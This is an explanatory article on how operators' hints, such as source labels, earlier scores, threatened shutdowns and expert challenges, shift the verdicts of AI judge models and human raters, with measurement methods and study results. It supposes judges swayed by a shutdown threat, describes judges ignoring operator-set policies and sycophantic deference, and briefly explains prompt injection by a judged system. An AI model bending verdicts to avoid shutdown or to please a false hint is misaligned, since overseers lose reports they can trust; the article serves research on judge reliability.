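# How operators' hints shift the verdicts of AI judges and human raters

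## What operators add to a judge's task

Developers of AI systems depend on verdicts about their systems' output, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two replies is better, or whether a message is safe to send. Some of these verdicts come from raters, who are people that grade, compare or label items, usually for pay. A growing share comes from judge models, which are language models that grade, compare or classify another system's output. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model).

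An operator is the person or organisation that sets up a judging task and writes the instructions for the judge model or rater. Operators often add hints to those instructions. A hint is anything they add that points towards a verdict without changing the material being judged, such as a remark that an expert has already failed the item, that the last score was 2, or that a low mark will shut the system down. Since the material stays the same, any systematic change in the verdicts comes from the hint. Such changes matter because people use the verdicts to rank AI models, train them and decide whether they are fit for release.

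### Raters, judge models and tool-using judges

Human judgement came first and is still the reference standard, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). It is also slow and expensive, and raters disagree with one another, but developers continue to use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public account of the company's tests on these models, mentions crowd workers who choose between model replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

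Judge models took over much of the volume because they can follow a written standard and apply it at machine speed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists what such a judge takes in: the type of evaluation (one item, a pair or a longer list), the criteria, the item itself and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a result such as a score, label or ranking, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. You and colleagues write the arrangement as a function,

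ŷ = J(x, C),

where x is the item, C is everything else the operator supplies and ŷ is the verdict. In these terms a hint h turns C into C + h and leaves x alone. Comparing J(x, C) with J(x, C + h) over many items shows what the hint does.

A judge of this sort can read only what the operator gives it. This is a problem when it judges the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps by running commands or editing files. The agent's log may look complete even though the database it was supposed to fill is empty. A tool-using judge can run code, query databases or inspect files before it gives a verdict. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, the judge is itself a coding agent. It can run shell commands and read and edit files, but it has no network access and may take up to 90 turns per case.

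In the formal description by You and colleagues, the judge starts from a state that contains the item and the initial context, picks a check, adds the result to its state, and uses the updated state to pick the next check. A hint in the initial context is therefore present before the first check, and can affect which evidence the judge looks for as well as how it weighs what it finds.

### Where the verdicts go

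Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are the most visible use of judge models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index that combines nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judge models do at least part of the grading on five of them, which together carry 60% of the weight. In one of the five, a judge model compares answers to 1,000 difficult questions with the official answers. The choice of judge has some effect on the published scores. When the firm upgraded its grader models in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the ranking stayed largely the same (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

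A judge's verdicts can be used to train a model. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a judge model checks each answer to a factual question against the known solution. Answers the judge marks correct earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The paper warns that a weak judge may accept long but wrong answers, and training then rewards the model for writing them.

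Content moderation applies the same kind of classifier to people's posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants language models to take over more than 90% of its review work for certain formats by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

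Safety testing now relies on judge models because there are so many transcripts. For its September 2026 release, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model in which an investigator model tried to draw out bad behaviour in simulated scenarios. A separate judge model, Claude Mythos 5, then scored the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, including deception, cooperation with misuse and attempts to get around human approval.

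The effect of such scores on release decisions is harder to document, because companies seldom publish how they weigh different results. Anthropic lists the audit among its pre-deployment evaluations and says that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. It also made the scores part of its public case for releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, saying at launch that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour.

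### The parts of a judging prompt

A judge model receives its task as text, called a prompt. Suppose a company that makes electric heaters asks a judge to mark its support chatbot's answers safe or unsafe. A customer has written that a heater switches itself off after an hour. The chatbot replies that a safety cut-out trips when dust blocks the vents, and advises the customer to unplug the heater, let it cool for half an hour, vacuum the vents and contact support if the problem returns.

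| Part of the prompt | Text in the chatbot example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | "You review answers from a support chatbot. Reply 'safe' or 'unsafe' and give your reason." | The operator |
| Rubric (the standard to apply) | "Mark an answer unsafe if following it could injure someone or damage property." | The operator |
| Item | The customer's message and the chatbot's answer | The customer and the chatbot write it; the operator selects it |
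| Added context | "Ticket 4471. Second review. First-pass screen: unsafe." | The operator, or software that the operator runs |

The right verdict under this rubric is "safe", and nothing in the system prompt points to a different one. The ticket number is neutral, but the last three words of the added context are a hint.

Published prompts follow much the same plan. One in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has a system prompt that asks for an impartial comparison of two assistants, names the qualities to consider and tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers. The message that follows has slots for the question and the two answers, but none for added context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that contains a task, an answer and a rubric, and asks for a score from 0 to 5.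 One version adds a short block headed "Attempt metadata", which gives the attempt number and the score that an earlier attempt supposedly received. The answer being judged is the same in every version.

The operator also decides what the judge does not see. On a test of questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis gives its judge the task, the answer and a single criterion, but withholds the name of the model that wrote the answer. A human rater's task has the same parts. Written guidelines serve as the system prompt and rubric, the screen shows the item, and any other field on that screen, such as a colleague's earlier label, is added context.

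Rubrics can also change verdicts, and for good reason. Anthropic uses a model as a rater to flag training episodes in which another model reasons about how it will be graded. It instructs the rater to count only cases where the task prompt had not itself described the grading. That rule changes many verdicts by defining what the label means. A hint suggests that a particular answer deserves the label "unsafe" without changing what "unsafe" means. A rubric can also contain a hint. If the heater company's rubric included the clause "as chatbot advice about heaters usually does", the clause would suggest a verdict without adding anything to the standard.

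### Five kinds of hint

The chatbot's answer can stay fixed while the operator changes a single sentence around it.

| Kind of hint | Sample sentence | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | "A licensed electrician wrote this answer for the chatbot." | Safe |
| Stated earlier verdict | "A first reviewer marked this answer unsafe." | Unsafe |
| Stated consequence | "If you mark this answer unsafe, we will shut the chatbot down tonight." | Safe, if the judge wants to avoid the shutdown |
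| Leading question | "Which part of this answer could hurt the customer?" | Unsafe |
| Challenge after the verdict | "Are you sure? I would have called that unsafe." | Unsafe, if the first verdict was "safe" |

A source label identifies who produced or endorses the item. Claims about majority opinion, such as "most customers find advice like this dangerous", work similarly but cite a crowd instead of a named source. Labels and earlier verdicts may be false, but a true one may provide real information about the item. A stated consequence provides no such information. For example, whether the company shuts the chatbot down tonight has no bearing on whether vacuuming a cold, unplugged heater is dangerous.

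A leading question is easy to overlook because it replaces a question the operator had to ask anyway. "Is this answer safe or unsafe?" leaves both verdicts open, whereas "Which part of this answer could hurt the customer?" presupposes that some part could. An operator can challenge a verdict only if the set-up allows a reply after the first verdict, as in a chat window or an automated second round.

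Real remarks often combine several kinds. "A senior electrician has already marked this answer unsafe" states an earlier verdict and credits it to someone with standing. An authoritative hint is one that the operator credits to a source presented as expert, official or senior. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, built their experiments on tool-using judges around one such hint, a sentence reporting that a domain expert had confidently found some of the task's requirements unmet. They also tried a much weaker remark, from an unnamed reviewer who admits to having "only skimmed" the work. They varied the position of their hints, placing them in the system prompt, in a closing message, and in the middle of the log that the judge was reading.

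### Leftovers and deliberate steering

Most hints probably get into prompts without anyone intending to influence the judge. Brown and colleagues observe that a deployed tool-using judge rarely receives a task without hints. Its prompt usually includes a note from an earlier reviewer, a label from a cheaper first screening, or a rubric written with a particular failure in mind. This is a general observation, not a measured frequency, but it is plausible given how such systems work. In the heater company's case, a small, cheap model might screen thousands of answers a day and flag any that mention electricity. The flagged answers then go to a better judge model, which also receives the flag because the software copies the whole record.

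Kapetanovic and colleagues identify three routes by which an old score can reach a new judge. It may be a metadata tag on a revised text, a label from an earlier stage of the pipeline, or part of the conversation when a model evaluates its own work in rounds. Their experiment copies a common setup in which texts that score below 4 out of 5 go back for revision and then return to the judge, while texts that pass do not return. Every old score the judge sees in this loop is therefore a failing one, even when the revision has fixed the fault.

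Some operators try to prevent this. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reviews each run in a fresh session that contains only that run, so nothing it inferred from other runs can affect the verdict. Anthropic asked one of its models to review a draft of its own safety assessment and included a note asking the model not to read or anchor on discussion of earlier reviews.

An operator can also use the same channel to seek a particular result. Brown and colleagues point out in their ethics statement that a false note about an earlier screening could get flawed work approved or correct work rejected. The heater company might add "Our safety team has already cleared this answer" because its software copies that field into every prompt, or because a manager needs the chatbot to pass before a product launch. The judge sees the same sentence either way and cannot tell from it which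 reason applies. An experiment that measures the sentence's effect therefore covers both careless and dishonest operators.

Text that the judged party plants in its own work is outside this subject. If a chatbot ended its answer with "Note to reviewers: this advice has passed inspection", the system under test would have changed the item being judged. Security researchers study such cases as prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material that a model is supposed to treat as data. A hint differs from planted text in who wrote it, regardless of where it appears in the prompt. The sentence that Brown and colleagues inserted halfway through an agent's log is a hint because the experimenters put it there, but it would have been planted text if the agent had written it.

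## When a changed verdict is an error, and how it is measured

A judge that changes its verdict after reading a hint has not necessarily made a mistake. An expert's opinion is evidence, and a judge that ignored a licensed electrician on an electrical question would lose useful information. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) raises this point against much of the research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree too readily with users. Many experiments count how often a model changes its answer after a user states an opinion. Some of those changes may be rational, and the count does not separate them from the rest. Experiments on operators' hints have the same problem, so they need a standard for reasonable deference.

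### How far an expert should move a judge

Bayes' rule provides such a standard. It is easiest to use with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If V is the claim that the judge's own verdict is right, and e is the expert's contrary remark, then

log [P(V | e) / P(not V | e)] = log [P(V) / P(not V)] + log [P(e | V) / P(e | not V)].

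The first term on the right is the judge's confidence before the remark. The last term is the weight of the remark, which depends on how much more often the expert would make it if the judge were wrong than if the judge were right.

Suppose the judge in the heater example is 80% sure that the chatbot's answer is safe. Its odds are 4 to 1, which has a natural logarithm of 1.39. An electrician then calls the answer unsafe. If the judge thinks electricians are right 90% of the time about both safe and unsafe answers, the remark has a weight of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20. Adding this to 1.39 gives −0.81, or a probability of about 31% that the answer is safe, so the judge should switch its verdict. The result changes if the electrician is less reliable, or if the judge has first run a test that makes it 99% sure.

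| Judge's confidence in its verdict | Expert's believed reliability | Log-odds after the remark | Probability left for the judge's verdict | Should it switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81 | 31% | Yes |
| 80% | 70% | 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 | 63% | No |
| 99% | 90% | 4.60 − 2.20 = 2.40 | 92% | No |

The remark lowers the judge's confidence in every row. A judge that returns a score could therefore reasonably lower the score a little, even in rows where a judge that returns a label should keep its verdict.

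Reliability here has to mean that the expert's remarks differ between good and bad items. A reviewer who marks every answer unsafe will often be right if most answers are unsafe, but their remark has zero weight (log 1).

The addition also assumes that, given the correct verdict, the expert's errors are unrelated to the judge's. If the electrician and the judge have misread the same ambiguous sentence, the remark deserves less weight than the table gives it. The same problem arises when one reviewer copies another. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an answer is safe, and two reviewers, each 70% reliable, have marked it unsafe. If the reviewers worked separately, the judge's confidence in "safe" should fall to 42%, and it should switch its verdict. If the second reviewer merely copied the first, the judge's confidence should fall only to 63%, and switching would mean counting one opinion twice.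 A judge can also count a single hint twice when the hint is in the system prompt, because it reads the hint before forming any view, and its own confidence may already include the expert's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues turn the rule into a test that needs no answer key. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. From these replies they calculate the probability the model should state after seeing the evidence, and compare it with the one it does state, with and without an opinion in the prompt. They also attribute the same opinion either to the user or to an unnamed third party. Because the opinion is the same, any larger shift towards it when it is attributed to the user is a response to the person, not to the information.

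This tests coherence, and a judge could pass while greatly overrating every expert. Social pressure can even improve the result. If a model normally reacts too little to evidence, an unjustified push in the right direction brings it closer to the Bayesian answer. Atwell and colleagues describe such cases as right for the wrong reason.

### When following a hint is undue

A shift towards a hint is undue if the hint is unrelated to the truth about the item, or if the judge has stronger evidence than the hint could provide. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the old scores were unrelated to the quality of the text because the experimenters drew them at random between 0 and 3.99. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a tool-using judge had stronger evidence than the hint. It queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred, but then failed the run because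 of a note that an expert had found it incomplete.

One objection to using random scores is that nobody told the judges they were random. A judge that took an old score for a real evaluation had some reason to use it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, since credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. By that standard, a judge that lowered its score slightly may have acted reasonably. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

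An operator mostly needs to know whether the verdict is reliable, whereas the objection concerns whether the judge reasoned badly. If a random number moves the score, the score partly reflects that number, even if each step seemed sensible to the judge. The objection is also weak when the judge has decisive evidence, because a direct count of the rows should outweigh a reviewer's unsupported claim.

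Experimenters can also tell the model how reliable a source is. Shapira and colleagues gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions, each with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and told them how often the claim's source had been right on earlier questions. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. But *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that the identity of the people said to hold a belief can outweigh the information in the signal.

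A hint can also mislead while being literally true. In one condition of *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a line in a record supplied to the judges correctly stated that no replacement for a document was on file. The judges caught fewer errors when the prompt included this line, even though they had both relevant documents. The same paper cites work in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so judges do not always follow the information they are given.

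### Information that ought to change a verdict

Keeping a verdict is also an error when the operator supplies a relevant fact or a new rule. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judge models (ten general-purpose models and three specialised safety classifiers) on requests that human annotators had labelled safe or unsafe.

To test how judges use facts, the researchers wrote 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the judges were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Explanations taken from other requests did not notably lower the score. Explaining regional terms in 779 French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests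 did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms.

The judges did worse when the policy changed. Under one new policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Under another, every mention of a listed topic counted as unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the safety policy made almost no difference to accuracy, which suggests the judges were largely applying a standard they had learned in training.

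Alloula and colleagues then replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety. The judges made more than twice as many of the required changes, though still not all of them. They could evidently apply much of the policy but failed to do so when the familiar words were present.

Bayes' rule does not justify this failure. A judge may weigh an expert's claim that an answer is unsafe against its own evidence, but the operator decides what "unsafe" means, so the judge's confidence in a different definition is irrelevant.

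Judges that change their verdicts readily are not necessarily better at telling relevant information from irrelevant. The judges in this study that reacted most to the correct explanations also tended to react most to the shuffled ones. Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added questions that the models had first answered wrongly, paired with a claim that backed the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a source described as trustworthy made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was less willing to change its answer at all, including when it should have, and an experiment that records only harmful changes would make this look like robustness.

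### The measures on one hundred items

Researchers measure a hint's effect in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same data. Suppose the heater company has 100 chatbot answers whose correct labels it knows. It runs the judge twice with exactly the same prompt and no hint, then once with the sentence "A first reviewer marked this answer unsafe" added to every item. These invented results show how many verdicts differ from the first run.

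| Correct label | Verdict in the first run | Items | Changed on repeat | Changed with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe (right) | 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe (right) | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Safe (wrong) | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| All | | 100 | 10 | 24 |

The verdict shift is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that receive a given verdict when the operator adds a hint. Here the judge marked 40 of 100 answers unsafe without the hint and 58 with it, a shift of 18 points towards "unsafe". This measure shows direction but can hide changes that cancel out. If a hint changed ten verdicts from safe to unsafe and ten from unsafe to safe, the shift would be zero.

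Brown and colleagues define the harmful flip rate as the share of right verdicts that become wrong with the hint. In the table, 16 of the 80 right verdicts became wrong, which is 20%. The helpful flip rate is the share of wrong verdicts that become right, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The helpful rate is twice the harmful one, yet accuracy fell from 80% to 72% because the judge started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

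Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give the exact condition under which changing verdicts raises accuracy when only two verdicts are possible. If a is the initial accuracy, h the share of right verdicts that are changed (the harmful flip rate) and b the share of wrong verdicts that are changed (the helpful flip rate), accuracy changes by (1 − a)b − ah. It therefore rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). To improve on an initial accuracy of 80%, a judge must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, and at 90% more than nine times as likely. All five models in their main experiment lost accuracy after an expert disagreed, even though they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones.

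A single count of changed verdicts hides this distinction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, criticise the usual flip rate because it treats a correction and a surrender alike. The count also includes changes that would have happened without any hint. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, deal with such chance changes in their experiment on models that return probabilities instead of text. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives an identical prompt again, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same when it receives the hinted prompt. The excess is the difference:

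excess = consistency rate − robustness rate.

For the heater company, the consistency rate is 90% and the robustness rate is 76%, so the excess is 14 percentage points. Attributing all 24 changes to the hint would have considerably overstated its effect.

The excess can slightly understate the hint's effect because, with only two possible verdicts, a random change can undo a change that the hint caused. Let q be the share of verdicts that the hint changes and r the share that chance changes. If the two act independently, the excess equals q(1 − 2r). In the example r is 10%, so q is 17.5%. Lukassen and colleagues prefer the uncorrected excess because hints and chance probably both change mainly the close calls, which makes independence doubtful. The excess never overstates the hint's effect, provided that chance changes hinted verdicts as often as repeated ones.

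### Controls that isolate the hint

Chance also affects harmful and helpful flips. In the invented table, repetition alone corrected 5 of the 20 wrong verdicts (25%), so luck accounted for much of the 40% helpful flip rate. Brown and colleagues reduce this noise by taking the majority of three runs without the hint and three with it. They attribute any remaining change to the hint, which is too strong a claim, because a judge that gives the right verdict on an item in 80% of its runs will still get a wrong majority about 10% of the time. They also examined helpful flips more closely and found that the hint had led the judge to investigate better in only about a third of them, which shows that outcomes alone can mislead.

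Adding any text to a prompt might change a judge's verdict, whatever the text says. Repeating the original prompt can't measure this effect, so researchers add placebo notes. Brown and colleagues used a note of the same length as the hint. Lukassen and colleagues, who tested whether judges treat social groups differently, included a note that one assistant was a software engineer. If the placebo changes as many verdicts as the hint, the hint's content has had no measurable effect. When the challenge comes after the verdict, the equivalent control is a neutral request to reconsider. Tang and Lin start three branches from the same first answer: neutral reflection, disagreement from an anonymous assistant, and disagreement from an assistant described as a specialist. Subtracting each branch's result from the next separates the effects of being asked again, of disagreement and of the expert label.

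An experiment should also include hints in both directions. A judge might become stricter whenever a prompt mentions a review, and if every hint said "unsafe", researchers would mistake that strictness for obedience to the hint. Brown and colleagues report separately how often a false note of failure overturns a correct pass and how often a false note of success overturns a correct fail.

They also make each hint contradict the judge's own earlier verdict. This means every verdict can change toward the hint, whereas 40 of the heater company's 100 verdicts already agreed with the hint. It also makes the hints unusually poor evidence. On a two-way question, a hint that always contradicts the judge is right only when the judge is wrong, so a judge with 80% accuracy receives hints that are right 20% of the time. The resulting flip rates measure how easily a contrary hint overturns a verdict,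 but they are of little use for estimating how many verdicts would change in a workplace where most hints agree with the judge.

When a judge compares two answers, the effect of a cue also depends on which answer carries it. Suppose a judge distrusts any answer with a citation, and an experimenter attaches invented citations only to the worse answers. The distrust pushes the judge towards the better answer, so its right verdicts stay right and some of its wrong ones become right. The judge looks robust although it is biased. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern in judges that return probabilities. The judges' median accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one.

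Experimenters must also avoid treating repeated verdicts on one item as if they were separate items. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable verdicts, but on only 20 texts. With more than 9,000 verdicts per text, they could measure precisely how the judges treat those texts but learn little about how they would treat others. They therefore calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole texts at random from each category, each with all its verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues did the same with their items. They also shuffled which of an item's verdicts counted as the repeat and which as the hinted one, to see how often an equally large excess would appear by chance.

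The choice of items affects the result even when the statistics are sound. Huang and Zhang asked ten models moral questions and compared each model's verdicts when the prompt included a contrary opinion with its verdicts when only that line was deleted. The share of verdicts changed by the opinion was about 40 percentage points higher on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on questions where 21 repeated answers had all agreed. Bayes' rule predicts part of this gap, since the same remark moves an undecided judge further than a confident one. A test made up of easy items will therefore underestimate how much a hint changes verdicts on hard ones.

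### The five-condition design

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) combines several of these controls in one experiment. A judge compares two summaries of the same document and may call a tie. The texts stay fixed while the labels change. One label attributes a summary to a language model, and the other to an older program that extracts sentences.

| Condition | What the judge sees | What it tests |
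|---|---|---|
| Blind | No source labels | The baseline verdict |
| True label | The label assigned as correct on each summary | Whether source information moves the verdict |
| Flipped label | The two labels exchanged | Whether the verdict follows the label or the text |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information | Whether the look of a credential is enough |
| Label revealed afterwards | Flipped labels first, then the true ones after the verdict | Whether the judge revises a verdict it has already given |

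The researchers call a judge cue-invariant if changing the labels leaves its verdicts and explanations unchanged. In the notation of the previous section, J(x, C + h) must then have the same distribution as J(x, C) for every label h.

In most of their tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same meaning. Neither summary is better, so a preference that changes with the label cannot come from a difference in quality. For the same reason, the "true" labels are true only because they were assigned that way, and a changed verdict is neither harmful nor helpful. These tests show whether a verdict depends on a label, but researchers need items with known answers to measure how much that dependence reduces accuracy.

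Tapwal and colleagues tested five small open models as judges. When the models gave a direct verdict and then saw the labels corrected, they changed that verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. A plain request to reconsider would probably have produced some of these changes too, but Tapwal and colleagues do not subtract the changes made on a neutral second look, like the one Tang and Lin use. They also report no confidence intervals.

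Their main measure of label-following also needs careful interpretation. It divides movement towards the favoured summary by all movement away from the blind baseline, so a judge that changed only one verdict, and changed it towards the favoured summary, would score close to the maximum. Judges that gave direct verdicts scored 1.00 under the true labels and close to zero under the flipped ones. If they had simply been following the labels, both scores should have been high.

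## Labels naming a source and claims about what most people think

Several experiments on hints use source labels or claimed majorities, and a few put the same labelled texts before both people and models.

### The same passages before people and models

Haverals and Martin (2026) ran the most direct comparison in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took thirty passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells an anecdote about a bus passenger in many styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same thirty styles. Judges saw an English translation of Queneau's version beside GPT-4's and chose which better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Each of 556 people judged five styles under one of three conditions: no labels, correct labels, or reversed labels that credited each text to the other author. Thirteen language models did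 the same task, judging each comparison three times.

| Judges | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, reversed labels | Difference between the two labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models judging texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

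People and models both favoured whichever text was labelled as human, and switching from correct to reversed labels shifted models' verdicts 2.5 times as much as people's. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the AI text's share by 7.5 points among people and 19.6 among models, and reversed labels raised it by 6.2 and 14.7. The shift between correct and reversed labels is therefore about twice the effect of adding one set of labels to an unlabelled pair.

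All 13 models shifted their verdicts more than people did. The shift, measured by Cohen's h (a standardised difference between two percentages), was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which 14 models each wrote all thirty styles and judged one another's texts against Queneau's. The shift persisted, so it doesn't depend on something peculiar to GPT-4's prose.

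The original labels differed in more than authorship. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so a judge might have been responding to a famous name or to the word "generated". Haverals and Martin tried two other pairs of labels on the models. One pair was plain ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored"), and the other presented the AI as the prestigious author ("written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human"). Both produced shifts of similar size. The plain labels also gave the same pattern when the researchers switched off random sampling. For the models, these results largely rule out Queneau's fame, the choice of verb and sampling noise as explanations.

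These checks were not repeated with people, so some of the 13.7 points may reflect respect for Queneau. If so, a plain "human" label would sway people less, and the gap between people and models would be even wider.

### Why taste may not carry over to facts

Judgments of literary style can't be checked against a correct answer. Without labels, the models as a group split almost evenly between the two authors, and a slight cue can decide a close call, as it did with Huang and Zhang's moral questions. A judge that checks an answer against a known solution usually starts with firmer grounds for its verdict.

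One of the thirty styles, the lipogram, did have a rule that anyone could check. The text had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose this text in 11 of 38 runs under correct labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, with the count falling from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33, although groups this small could differ that much by chance. The example suggests that a label can sway a model even when there is a checkable rule. But language models are notoriously poor at spotting single letters, so many of these judges probably missed the errors.

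On a task closer to factual judging, people were more easily swayed than AI judges. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each person saw the same source label on every comment, or no label.

Flawed comments scored 2.40 without a label and 3.35 with the label "written by human". Sound comments scored about the same in every condition, so the human label removed roughly two thirds of the difference in score between sound and flawed comments. The label "written by human with AI assistance" raised the score of flawed comments about as much, to 3.37. Every comment in the experiment was in fact written by a human with AI assistance.

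GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. Their scores differed slightly between conditions overall, but no two labels differed significantly after Nahar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. They suggest that sensitivity to labels depends on the task and the model, noting that Sun and colleagues did find label effects when models rated how much they trusted a text.

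The two experiments differ in more than whether they tested taste or logic. Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side and forced a choice, which invites a comparison of authors. Nahar and colleagues' models rated one comment at a time and were mostly newer. Any of these differences could explain why the models held steady, so the results don't support a general ranking of people and models by how easily labels sway them.

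False labels can also affect people more than true ones. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), correct source labels explained little about people's ratings beyond what the advice itself conveyed. But people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice 0.42 standard deviations higher when it was labeled as coming from another source than when it had no label.

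### Expert, human, model, unknown

An operator can name a source more precisely than "human" or "AI". Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added sentences such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field" after the two texts, then swapped the labels and asked again. The texts kept their positions, so a general preference for the first answer cancels out.

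GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as coming from an expert and the other as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The table gives this difference in percentage points for each pair of labels, with positive values favouring the label named first.

| Labels exchanged | GPT-4o, factual answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
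|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human and unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human and language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model and unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

From these figures, Marioriyad and colleagues rank the expert label first, followed by human, language model and unknown. The evidence for ranking expert above human is weaker, because no judge compared those two labels directly. That ranking is based on the expert label having a larger lead over "unknown" than the human label did, for one model and one kind of question.

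The small shifts could also be due to chance, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. A shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts in 100. Even if only four verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight. The 18-point expert effect and the 14- to 22-point effects on stories are much harder to attribute to chance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found the same order. It tested six judge models, again with 100 pairs of each kind, and added labels for the text's date and for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On factual answers, source labels shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3 70B by only 6 or 7 points.

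Date labels shifted verdicts more. Swapping "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)" moved GPT-4o's choices among factual answers by 30 points towards the 2025 label, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices among stories by 71. The judges seldom mentioned the labels in their explanations. Some of the 30-point shift could be reasonable, because an old date is weak evidence that a scientific explanation may be obsolete, but the shift for stories is harder to justify.

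### Labels that interact with the text

In these experiments a label acts roughly like a bonus or a penalty for one side, but the effects of nationality labels are less simple. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the status of Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source, and the others credited the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

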